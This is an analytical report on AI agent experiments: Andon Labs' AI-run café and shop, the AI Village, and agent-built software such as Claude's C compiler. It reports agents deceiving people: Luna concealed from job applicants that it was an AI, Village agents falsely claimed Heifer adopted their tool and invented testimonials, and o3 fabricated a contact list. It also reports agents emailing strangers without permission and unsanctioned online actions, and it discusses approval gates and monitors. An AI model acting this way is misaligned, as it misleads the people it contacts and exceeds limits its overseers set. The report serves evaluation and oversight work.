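Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona had applied for the permits, advertised the jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and chosen the staff. If so, Mona did some of the work that the founders had done themselves in San Francisco.

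Mona was bad at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes these stories from Andon Labs' own post in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

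A barista confirmed the over-ordering to Euronews, listing 10 litres of oil, 9 litres of coconut milk and 15 kg of canned tomatoes. The two accounts disagree about the weight of the tomatoes, but the shelf and the barista's account make it hard to doubt that Mona ordered too much. The episode also shows how much the café depends on its staff to catch Mona's mistakes, such as ordering eggs that nobody can cook, before they affect customers.

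The café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to an AFP report in Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that by early May it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The sales and customer figures are consistent if the café had been open for about 20 days, since each customer would then have spent roughly $3.50 to $5.70, about the price of a coffee. The café was running out of money even though it attracted plenty of visitors.

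### What the workers were promised and told

Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company said in its launch post that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, and added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). In Stockholm, Hanna Petersson told AFP that Mona had offered good pay, and that the company would have intervened if Mona had not.

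These protections are valuable, especially because staff would otherwise lose their wages if the experiment failed. That is a good reason to accept a less informative experiment. An offer of terrible pay would have been vetoed, so these shops can't show what happens to workers when an agent has the final word.

Guaranteed pay doesn't solve every problem. One Stockholm barista was happy with his salary but said that the agent, Mona, messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies. Hanna Petersson said that examining such problems is part of the experiment, but the company could forbid night messages and out-of-pocket purchases now and still record each attempt by the agent.

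In April, SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) accused Luna of unequal pay. With so few staff, a difference in pay doesn't establish a pattern, but Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would be responsible for it. Responsibility could be less clear elsewhere. Emrah Karakaya, an academic at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, told UNB that a food safety problem at the café would raise questions about who was to blame.

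Applicants had less protection than employees, whose pay was guaranteed. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna chose not to tell some candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make hiring harder. Those candidates gave their time to an experiment without knowing it.

Andon Labs could have discovered the concealment by hiring people to play the applicants, even if it had to leave the choice to Luna to find out. Now that the company knows the agent will hide what it is, a line in each job advertisement disclosing that Luna is an AI would protect real applicants and take almost no effort.

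### Who saw what

According to Fortune, Lukas Petersson says the businesses have no human "decision-makers". But the clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the AI, to check the stockroom, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a "decent manager", particularly because it is flexible about time off.

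The clerk has seen far more of Luna's work than any visitor, but Andon Labs pays his wages. His account fits the record better than Petersson's does, because people chose the location, banned price tags, prompted the dismissal and carried it out.

The reports that the shop had few customers come from brief visits. SFGate's reporter found nobody else there on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in during the first hour or so of his shift and that neither had bought anything. These visits may not be typical, but they are consistent with the drop in the shop's balance, which SFGate says had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. The shop displays its sales on screens, down to the dollar.

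| Claim | What the operator offers | What outsiders add |
|---|---|---|
| The office machines largely stopped making weekly losses | A chart combining all locations | No audit cited |
| Reporters got the vending agent to give goods away | Anthropic acknowledges it | The reporters took part themselves |
| Mona ordered food the café could not use | Andon Labs' post | A barista's list and a public shelf |
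| Andon Market has used up $40,000 of its budget | Screens showing its sales | SFGate's report of the balance |
| The dismissed worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts | Andon Labs' account | No independent record cited |

The dismissal is the least well supported major claim here. The press accounts draw on Andon Labs but differ about who carried it out. Stan says that people did, while Barmann describes Luna going through the process and informing the worker. Barmann quotes the company and Petersson but not the worker, whose version might be different. A full log of the exchange would show who wrote to whom, but not whether the attendance figures were right.

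Andon Labs has reasons to publicise both successes and failures. It earns money by testing models for AI companies, and in September it announced Pion, a platform where other people can hand their businesses over to agents. The company may gain from the shop even while the shop loses money, because funny mistakes bring attention and competent agents help to sell the platform. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. These incentives don't make the company's reports false, and it has published plenty that makes its agents look foolish.

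Journalists also have an incentive to focus on the agent's mistakes, because a shop that orders too many candles makes a better story than one that restocks its soap on time. Several of the articles seem to treat the mistakes as comedy. Press coverage is therefore likely to understate how much routine work the agent does competently, and the operator's own account is likely to understate routine human help.

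### What the profit figure leaves out

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April. If SFGate's figure for September measures the same thing, the shop lost another $27,000 over roughly the next four and a half months, or about $6,000 a month, which is less than its monthly rent of $7,500. Either sales covered all the wages, stock and model fees and part of the rent, or the figures leave out some of these costs.

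The second explanation seems more likely, although confirming it would take a full set of accounts. SFGate reports that revenue was far below the cost of running the model, so sales could hardly have paid for everything else too. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the shop "Anthropic-backed", and another Axios report says money from Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover rent and operations for three years.

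Over three years the rent comes to $270,000, almost three times the agent's whole budget. Whether Luna is "losing money fast", as Slashdot put it in a headline, depends heavily on who pays the rent. Depending on whether it pays Cow Hollow rent, a shop could fail under a good manager or look profitable under a poor one.

Luna did not choose its location, and it cannot put price tags on the shelves. Having to phone an AI to buy a soft drink probably drives some customers away, but it also attracts people who want to see the AI. The shop also got national press coverage in its first month, which few new boutiques do. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice 13 days after opening, concedes that some customers come out of curiosity and that this won't sustain a three-year lease. It also claims that revenue was growing, though growth is easy to achieve so soon after opening.

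Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and the founders thought this unlikely. Four months after opening, the shop still had not made a profit. A sensible manager with the same lease might also have lost money but would probably have expected to, so the missed prediction suggests a weakness in Luna's forecasting that the loss alone would not.

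To learn how good the agent is, Andon Labs would need to give a human manager the same job, with the same budget, location and staff, and have them work through the same cameras and telephone. Customers would have to believe that both shops were run by AI, or that neither was, because otherwise only one would benefit from the novelty. One shop of each kind would still be too few, because a competitor opening across the street could decide the result, but few people will pay to run a dozen shops for an evaluation.

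Andon Labs could run a cheaper comparison inside the existing shop by letting Luna stock and price half the shelves and an experienced shop buyer the other half, swapping sides every few weeks. Both halves would have the same rent, visitors, publicity and awkward checkout, so a difference in profit per shelf would mostly come from how the goods were chosen and priced. Customers should not know who runs which half.

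Testing Luna as an employer would require separate measures. Andon Labs could count shifts with nobody assigned, forgotten holiday requests, and days between a repeated problem and Luna's first action. It could also record the hours its own staff spend on the shop and charge the shop for them at a normal wage. Petersson's remark that a human boss would have acted sooner is plausible but untested, because no human boss has run the shop.

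## Agents pursuing public goals among people who did not sign up

Agents in the AI Village pursue goals that can lead them to contact anyone with an email address, whereas people who visit an AI-run shop have at least chosen to walk in. The goals have included raising money for charity, holding an event and building a readership. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run the Village every weekday since 1 April 2025.

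Each agent has its own Linux computer, an internet connection and a Google account, and shares a group chat with the others. It looks at a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and gets a new screenshot. According to AI Village, the project's newsletter, about every 40 actions the agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts afresh with those notes. A mistake in the notes can therefore last a long time.

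Most accounts of the Village come from the people who run it. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December. Tekofsky works for AI Digest and coauthored the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, which includes the Village, so that survey is not an independent check. But the transcripts are open to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them.

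### Almost $2,000 for charity

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, as Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap*. The agents had set a target of $7,000 in their notes, which AI Digest published, and they reached 28% of it. Staff had named no figure, and by their looser standard the agents largely succeeded.

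Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a page on the donation site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Reddit suspended another agent, o1, for being a bot. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's site, which may contain errors, several agents kept typing the subject of an email into the address field and wrote so many planning documents that staff had to urge them to do something else.

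Viewers could write in the agents' chat at the time, and some of them helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors using an email address it had invented, then tried to work out why the message wouldn't send until a person pointed out that the address was not real. Other viewers asked for video games and maths lessons. Staff replaced three of the original four agents with newer models during the month. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in the Village as setup only, which is inaccurate for this period.

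The total is easy to trust because the money went through a donation site that the agents did not control, but it is less clear what the total measures. In April 2026, staff repeated the goal with much more capable models and no viewers in the chat, and the agents raised only $510. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports 17 donors.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that people watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025. A year later, AI agents were no longer a novelty and fewer people were excited to watch. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Donations fell by three-quarters while the models improved, so the amount raised evidently depends heavily on the audience.

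For a while, the 2026 agents also misjudged their own result. They had found a public page from the previous year showing $232 and took it for the full total, but it covered only part of the money. After someone told them about the mistake, an agent posting as gemini-3-1-pro corrected the claim publicly in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* By then the agents had raised $320.

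### A poverty tool that one charity declined

In autumn 2025, staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that helps people find out which benefits they may qualify for, and four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, and both said no.

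Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director had tested the tool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had understood the rejection it received, but after dozens of emails it was telling people that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

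The agents had built the website, but their emails made false claims about its adoption, and a reader could have discovered this only by asking Heifer.

It is unclear whether to call this lying. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof, and Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive. Staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (less than 0.1%) in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. Because staff were looking for stated intentions, they would have missed most of what the agents wrote about Heifer.

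In their next campaign, for a daily word puzzle, the agents again made false claims, inventing testimonials from teachers, though this time no confusing rejection could explain them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails across the two campaigns, all of them truthful.

### What outsiders could count

For several other goals, there is also an outcome that someone outside the project could count.

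| Goal | Outcome | Help from people |
|---|---|---|
| Charity, 2025 | $1,984 in donations | Viewers advised the agents and gave much of the money |
| Charity, 2026 | $510 in donations | No viewers in the chat |
| Event, 2025 | 23 people in a San Francisco park | Viewers took part in the chat |
| Event, 2026 | 15 people at a hired venue | A human organiser for a week, with $1,000 to spend |
| Newsletter, 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week | No viewers in the chat, but they were often the audience |
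| Poverty, 2025 | A working website that one charity declined | No viewers in the chat |

Larissa Schiavo, the organiser of the 2026 event, had run events in San Francisco before and could push back on the agents' ideas. She signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening at the venue, according to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), another summary written by an AI. More than 70 people had said they would come, so the turnout of 15 was disappointing. But with this much human help, even a full room would have been weak evidence that agents can organise an event on their own.

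### Lost hours and newer models

While planning the 2025 event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but the other agents acted as if it did, and the group lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky found that o3 often invented placeholder details when it could not find real ones, then later treated them as real. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed being stuck to faulty software, when it was clicking in the wrong places. It published a plea for help, and staff eventually stepped in.

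Models from late 2025 did much better. GPT-5.2 did not abandon its goals for spreadsheets as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. Opus 4.5 also made 18 exhibits for an online museum, and 3.7 Sonnet made eight. The two Claude models worked on the same goals at the same time, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the two fundraisers.

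They measure speed, though, and the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. The Village also runs a single long-running copy of most models, each with its own notes, so a bad habit could come from the model or from that copy's history. Tekofsky treats the results as proof that something can happen and warns against generalising from them.

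Newer models are not reliably honest either. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were among the newest models in the Village when they made some of the boldest claims about Heifer.

### Hundreds of emails to strangers

Over two weeks that autumn, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false statements. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. AI Digest described this in a post on 21 November but had not yet told the agents to stop.

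On Christmas Day, staff gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers and wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The email to Pike praised his career in several paragraphs and ended with a notice that an AI system had sent it. Pike responded with a furious public post. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's page as saying that van Rossum and another developer, Dan Abramov, also complained.

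In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the Village's public records to work out what had happened. Willison argued that AI Digest missed the point in November by focusing on the errors in the emails. Agents will make mistakes, but in Willison's view only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and that they probably should have done so when the agents were working on the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. Gizmodo reports that he defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents approach open-ended goals.

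Reading one thank-you note takes little time, but as agents improve, messages sent with the same bad judgment will reach more people. In the autumn, most of the intended recipients got nothing because the agents had made up their addresses. Opus 4.5 was able to find a working address, check it and confirm that its message had gone out.

### Stopping an email before it leaves

Kapoor and colleagues cite the Village's emails as another reason for the live monitoring they recommended after the App Store run. The Village was already streaming its agents to the public, but watching the stream did not make anyone responsible for stopping them. Opus 4.5 reported having Pike's address about six minutes before it reported sending the email, so a daily check of the log would have come far too late to stop it.

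According to the newsletter's 2026 FAQ, agents in the Village must now get staff approval before they contact a person or post on a website meant for people. They submit the recipient and text of each message, and staff approve it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents can still reply freely to anyone who wrote to them first.

This makes the test less realistic. An open-ended goal partly tests whether an agent can tell a welcome message from a nuisance, and now a member of staff makes the final decision. Staff could measure the agent's judgment by recording how many of its requests they refuse, but they cannot find out how the recipients of the refused messages would have reacted, or how the agent would have handled a complaint. The agent may also write more carefully because someone will read its requests. These losses are worth accepting because the alternative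 is to collect the missing evidence from strangers.

The approval step also relies on the agent following instructions. Willison points out that an agent with a browser could sign up for a new email account, so removing its Google account would not have been enough. A monitor still has to look for messages the agent never submitted for approval.

In the UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs, and one put pressure on a real software maintainer. At that rate, an evaluator who did ten pilot runs would have a better than 40% chance of missing this behaviour entirely.

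### What evaluators owe outsiders

A stranger who gets an email from an agent has no arrangement with the evaluator, whereas Apple had four weeks' notice before CRUX published its experiment, and the staff of Andon Market have guaranteed pay.

Evaluators should at least disclose that the sender is an AI and who is responsible for it. In 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in the opening lines of a fundraising post on a human forum. The email Pike received was less clear about who was responsible. It came under the name Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The email's notice, as Willison reproduces it, also gave no address for complaints and no way to refuse further messages. Pike, a well-known programmer, could expect an answer when he complained on social media, but most people can't.

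A serious argument against disclosure is that people treat an AI differently once they know what it is. In the Village, some people donated because they enjoyed watching AI agents raise money, while Pike objected to getting thanks from a machine. A scammer would not disclose anything, so a test in which agents always disclose that they are AIs is weak evidence of how well they could deceive people.

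For most of the Village's goals, this objection is weak. An honest charity that used an agent to promote a benefits website ought to say so, so a test with disclosure is more realistic than one without it. The objection is stronger for tests of spam or fraud, but evaluators could run those on volunteers. Staff at several charities could agree to receive some AI-written pitches among their ordinary mail over a few months, without being told which ones until afterwards. Volunteers would probably be more suspicious than usual, but if the evaluators also sent pitches written by people, the suspicion would affect both kinds and the comparison would still be useful.

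Evaluators can't always get consent before an agent contacts someone, and a notice inside the email comes too late. Strict limits can offer some of the same protection. An evaluator could allow an agent a handful of first messages per goal, only to addresses that staff have checked, with no follow-up unless the person replies. These limits would have prevented the agents from attempting 300 emails in two weeks.

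When an agent causes harm, the evaluator should repair it. In the poverty campaign, the agents told other charities that Heifer had endorsed a tool it had twice declined. Tekofsky's posts describe the false claims openly but mention no correction to the people who received them. Only a few dozen emails were delivered, so staff could have written to every recipient in an afternoon.

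## Developers' demonstrations checked by outsiders

Anyone can download a program and try it, whereas nobody outside Andon Labs can rerun its boutique. In early 2026, Anthropic, the code-editor company Cursor and the internet company Cloudflare each announced that AI agents had built a large piece of software. Other programmers tried the results, read the code and posted what they found. Their reports help establish whether the software does what the developer claims and how much credit the agents deserve, which announcements tend to leave unclear.

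### A C compiler for $20,000

Among these demonstrations, outsiders have checked Carlini's C compiler most thoroughly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same code for two weeks without internet access. Each agent ran in a loop, so a new session began whenever one finished. An agent claimed a task by saving a text file in a shared folder, which stopped other agents from doing the same task. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 in model fees.

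According to Carlini, the compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three processor families. It also compiles the database SQLite and the game Doom, and passes 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a long-established C compiler.

Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. It relies on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because Claude's version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and its linker, which joins the pieces into one program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with optimisation turned off.

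Some critics later repeated points from this list. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes critics who objected to the borrowed assembler and linker, which Carlini had already disclosed.

A Hacker News commenter who reports spending nearly a decade getting the Clang compiler to build Linux treats building Linux, starting it up and generating correct code as separate milestones. The commenter accepted that Claude's build starts up, but only because Carlini had written that it does.

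### The program that would not compile

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on the example in the project's own instructions, "Hello world", which is typically a beginner's first program. The report drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

In *Fix #1*, the GitHub user figitaki (2026) traced the failure to the list of folders where Claude's compiler looked for standard files that come with the installed GCC. Even a simple C program needs a few of these files. The list covered only GCC versions 10 to 14, but recent versions of Fedora and Ubuntu come with GCC 15 or later. Similar programs compiled without trouble on the Google machine used for *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC*.

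The users followed the instructions on ordinary, up-to-date systems, so the failure was not their mistake. But it came from a small packaging fault, so it is very weak evidence about whether the compiler can translate C. figitaki proposed adding the missing folders on 6 February, though other users replied that this would not help on their systems. Anthropic had still not merged the change at the end of April.

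### Rebuilding Linux and SQLite

*CCC vs GCC* (2026), another blog post, describes a more ambitious attempt to build the same version of Linux with GCC and with Claude's compiler on identical virtual machines. GCC succeeded. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linking step produced 40,784 errors and no working kernel.

This seems to contradict Carlini, but the two builds may have used different assemblers. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. The blogger used GCC for the kernel's assembly files and start-up code, but apparently left the rest to the assembler that Carlini had called buggy. The errors came from malformed entries in the files passed to the linker, and a faulty assembler could produce such entries. Repeating the build with GCC's assembler would test this explanation. Without that test, the failed build casts doubt on the claim about Linux but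 doesn't refute it.

The blogger also compiled SQLite with each compiler and ran 42 database operations. Both versions gave the same answers, but Claude's took two hours and six minutes while GCC's unoptimised version took 10.3 seconds. The blogger reported a 737-fold slowdown.

One query accounts for about 98% of those two hours. Without it, the version built with Claude's compiler would have been roughly 12 to 16 times slower, which is still poor but much closer to what Carlini had led readers to expect.

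The post's explanation also fails to account for that query, which ran 158,000 times slower. The post estimates that clumsy handling of variables made each step about four times slower, and that memory delays slowed it by a further two to three times. Together these make a step at most 12 times slower, and repeating the step a billion times does not increase the ratio.

GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly to have gone through a billion steps, so it must have used a shortcut that the other version missed. Perhaps Claude's compiler mistranslated the part of SQLite that chooses how to run a query, which would waste time without changing the answer. The blogger's measurements can't confirm this, but it would be more worrying than slow code, because it would mean a wrong translation had passed every correctness check in the comparison.

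### Two hundred thousand random programs

Compilers sometimes mistranslate a program without any warning, and such errors are hard to find by hand. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* includes handwritten tests of memory layout, macros, function pointers and unusual decimal values. Claude's compiler produced the same results as GCC on all of them.

Regehr (2026) used a much harsher method. Regehr's research group develops Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. Someone had already run both tools on Claude's compiler and posted that it mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

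Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the fault. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 programs found no more errors, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. The repaired compiler's true error rate on the kinds of program these tools generate is therefore probably below 2 in 100,000.

Two weeks before Regehr's post, Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, read the code and predicted in *The Claude C Compiler* that Claude's compiler would not generalise well beyond its tests. Lattner thought several design choices looked like ways to pass tests instead of general solutions.

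The prediction was right about the compiler Anthropic released, which got about one in seven Csmith programs wrong. It now looks too pessimistic about the design. Regehr had considered it quite possible that the compiler could never handle C programs in general, but if the agents had fitted the whole compiler to its tests, 11 repairs should not have been enough.

Regehr still wasn't very impressed. The bugs were basic, of a kind Regehr could not recall ever finding in GCC, and the two tools cover only part of the language. Regehr thought people who work on production compilers would not find this one useful even as a prototype. Codex and Regehr's tools made the repairs in Regehr's own copy of the compiler, so the repairs don't count towards what Claude achieved.

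### How much of the compiler was Claude's

Carlini writes that the agents worked "without active human intervention", which is true in the sense that nobody approved each step. But most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and feedback that the agents relied on. When the agents kept breaking old features near the end of the project, Carlini added stricter automatic checks. These checks shaped the result as much as a message to the agents would have. The $20,000 does not include Carlini's time.

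The agents also had help from GCC, an existing compiler. They got stuck on the Linux kernel because all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel and Claude's compiler for only a random selection of files, so if the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files. This let the agents work on different bugs again, but it was only possible because they had a finished compiler to compare with.

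Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation", meaning the agents had no internet access. Programmers normally use the term for work by people who have not seen the code they are recreating. Lattner has no doubt that Claude's training data included GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang, and considers parts of the new compiler effectively a translation of them. Lattner does not object to this, having learned from GCC while building Clang. He found nothing new in the compiler's design.

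The compiler is real despite these caveats. Lattner compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't produce one as capable in six months. But the caveats limit what the project shows. An agent writing a compiler for a newly invented language would have no GCC to check against and no test suite to download, so $20,000 is not a reasonable estimate of what that would cost.

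### A browser in a screenshot

Cursor chose to build a web browser, a project at least as ambitious. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. An earlier arrangement without planners had failed because the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

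Lin provides a screenshot and a link to the code, but doesn't report the cost or any test results. Lin writes of "trillions of tokens", and one trillion would cost about $9 million at the average price Carlini paid. Cursor used different models and may have paid far less, but without a reported cost, readers can't tell whether the browser cost more or less than a team of engineers would have.

The number of lines isn't much help either. Carlini found that agents often rewrite functions that already exist, and assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Some of Cursor's million lines may also be duplicates.

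Users reported that they could not build the browser from the released code. Lin's post does not identify the version that produced the screenshot or explain how to build it, so a failed build could come from broken code, missing instructions or the user's computer. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reposts Simon Willison's comments, does describe the browser running. It showed a mostly correct Google home page with a garbled tab name, badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for general use.

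In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) recalled predicting that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought that Cursor might have done it three years early. That depends on what counts as a full browser. Cursor's still needs work, since it has trouble with the buttons on Google's home page.

Lin mentions two less eye-catching projects for which the evidence may be better. In one, an agent made video rendering in a Cursor product 25 times faster, and the company merged the code for release. In the other, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own software to a different framework. That code passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful review. Cursor has to maintain any code it merges, so it has more reason to be strict than it did with the browser, but outsiders still have to rely on its account of both results.

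### Ready-made tests

Cloudflare's vinext, one of the projects mentioned in Kapoor and colleagues' survey, reimplements Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare claimed that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js interface, the functions and settings that a website's code can use. Outsiders then found security flaws in vinext and pointed out that it relied heavily on existing tests.

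The 94% coverage figure is a reasonable measure of vinext's compatibility, and the security flaws don't contradict it. A page can load correctly in every test and still show one customer's details to another, because the tests don't check for the unintended behavior an attacker looks for. Anyone deciding whether to put a website on vinext would also need a security review.

The reliance on existing tests matters more for deciding who deserves credit. The people who wrote those tests had already specified much of the framework's behaviour in a form a computer can check, which is a large part of designing software. Willison, in the comments that Conffab reposted, calls such test suites the "cheat code" for building a browser.

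Developers could learn how much the tests help by giving the agents half of them and withholding the rest. If the software did much worse on the hidden half, the agents would have been fitting their code to the tests. Regehr's random programs served as a similar hidden test for the compiler, though only after its release.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

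Both statements could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from proposing the central idea to tidying up an analysis. The dispute is about credit, so it would remain unresolved even if laboratories repeated the experiments and confirmed that the enzymes work as described.

To settle it, someone would need dated records of what the group already knew, what it gave Claude, and what Claude added. Someone could also pose the same question to a fresh copy of the model without the group's findings, much as CRUX did with its unpublished papers. Success would show that Claude could have made the discovery, though not that it did so the first time. The developers would also have to check that the findings had not since entered the model's training data.

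### How much each kind of check is worth

The table lists five kinds of evidence about a developer's claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer's account | Limits that the developer knows about and admits | Faults that the developer did not look for or mention |
| 2. A released product | Failures in ordinary use, such as the "Hello world" error | Rare faults, and how much people helped |
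| 3. Released logs | Human help, abandoned approaches and borrowed answers | Work done outside the logged run, and faults that the agent never met |
| 4. A rerun by outsiders | Results that depend on the developer's own machine or set-up | Weaknesses in the developer's choice of test |
| 5. A test that outsiders design and run | Faults that the developer's tests do not cover | Anything the new test leaves out, and who did the work |

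This order applies to judging whether a result is true, but not to judging how much of it was the agent's work, because testing the finished product can't show who made it. Regehr's tools would have found the same 11 bugs if Carlini had written every line by hand. Logs are the best evidence on the list for judging how much the agent did. Anthropic released the compiler's full history of code changes, which is a partial log, and Lattner could see from it that the agents had set out the basic architecture in their first major contribution.

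Tests of the same kind can also differ greatly in difficulty, and it takes expertise to know where a compiler is likely to fail. The blogger and the researcher both designed their own tests, but the blogger wrote a few small programs, while the researcher generated hundreds of thousands at random. Only the random programs exposed code that the compiler had translated incorrectly.

Outsiders also make mistakes, such as the wrong explanation for the slow SQLite query. *CCC vs GCC* provides its scripts, results and a breakdown by query, so a reader can find the error. Outside critics deserve no more trust than developers if they publish only their conclusions.

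The outsiders here reran only the compiler, which requires a free download and an ordinary computer. Rerunning the 16 agents would also require Carlini's tests and instructions, access to the same model, and the same budget.

### What outsiders need

Regehr didn't need permission to test the compiler, because its code was public and the testing tools were Regehr's own. Testing an agent directly requires the developer's permission, since the developer controls the model.

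Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release. An evaluator who gets a model on launch day can report a dangerous ability only after the public has access to it. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to run long tasks. The App Store run, for example, took more than a week to produce a result.

They also want legal safe harbours, which are promises not to penalise evaluators for breaking the normal terms of service during legitimate safety testing. To find out whether an agent will help send spam, for instance, an evaluator has to ask it to. Without protection, the evaluator could lose the account or face a lawsuit. But a developer's promise can't excuse an evaluator whose agent breaks into another company's computers, and it can't give consent on behalf of strangers involved in the test.

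Giving evaluators access and protection does little for the public if the developer can veto their report. Some delay is reasonable, as when CRUX warned Apple in advance. An agreement could set a fixed deadline and let the developer correct factual errors or remove details that would help an attacker, while leaving the conclusions to the evaluator. It should also let the evaluator disclose what the developer refused to show. Otherwise, readers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement.

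In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These evaluators could see training runs, internal tests and failed attempts that never appear in a published log. They would also depend on the company for their access, and perhaps for their pay, so it matters who can appoint and remove them. On the scale above, both promises are still developers' accounts. A report from named evaluators would be better evidence if it said what they asked to see, what the company refused to show them and whether the company could change the text.

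## Telling inability from refusals, rules and broken environments

An outside evaluator with full access to an agent still has to work out whether a run failed because of inability, a refusal, a rule or broken equipment. The remedy depends on the cause. Replacing a broken tool often takes no more than an afternoon, but fixing a lack of ability may require waiting for a better model, and a refusal may be what the developer intended.

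### Working through one failed run

Suppose a bakery wants a permit to sell at a street market, and an evaluator asks an agent to get one through the city's website. The agent has to fill in a form, upload an insurance certificate, enter the owner's identity number and pay a fee. After two hours and 400 actions, the agent stops without a permit.

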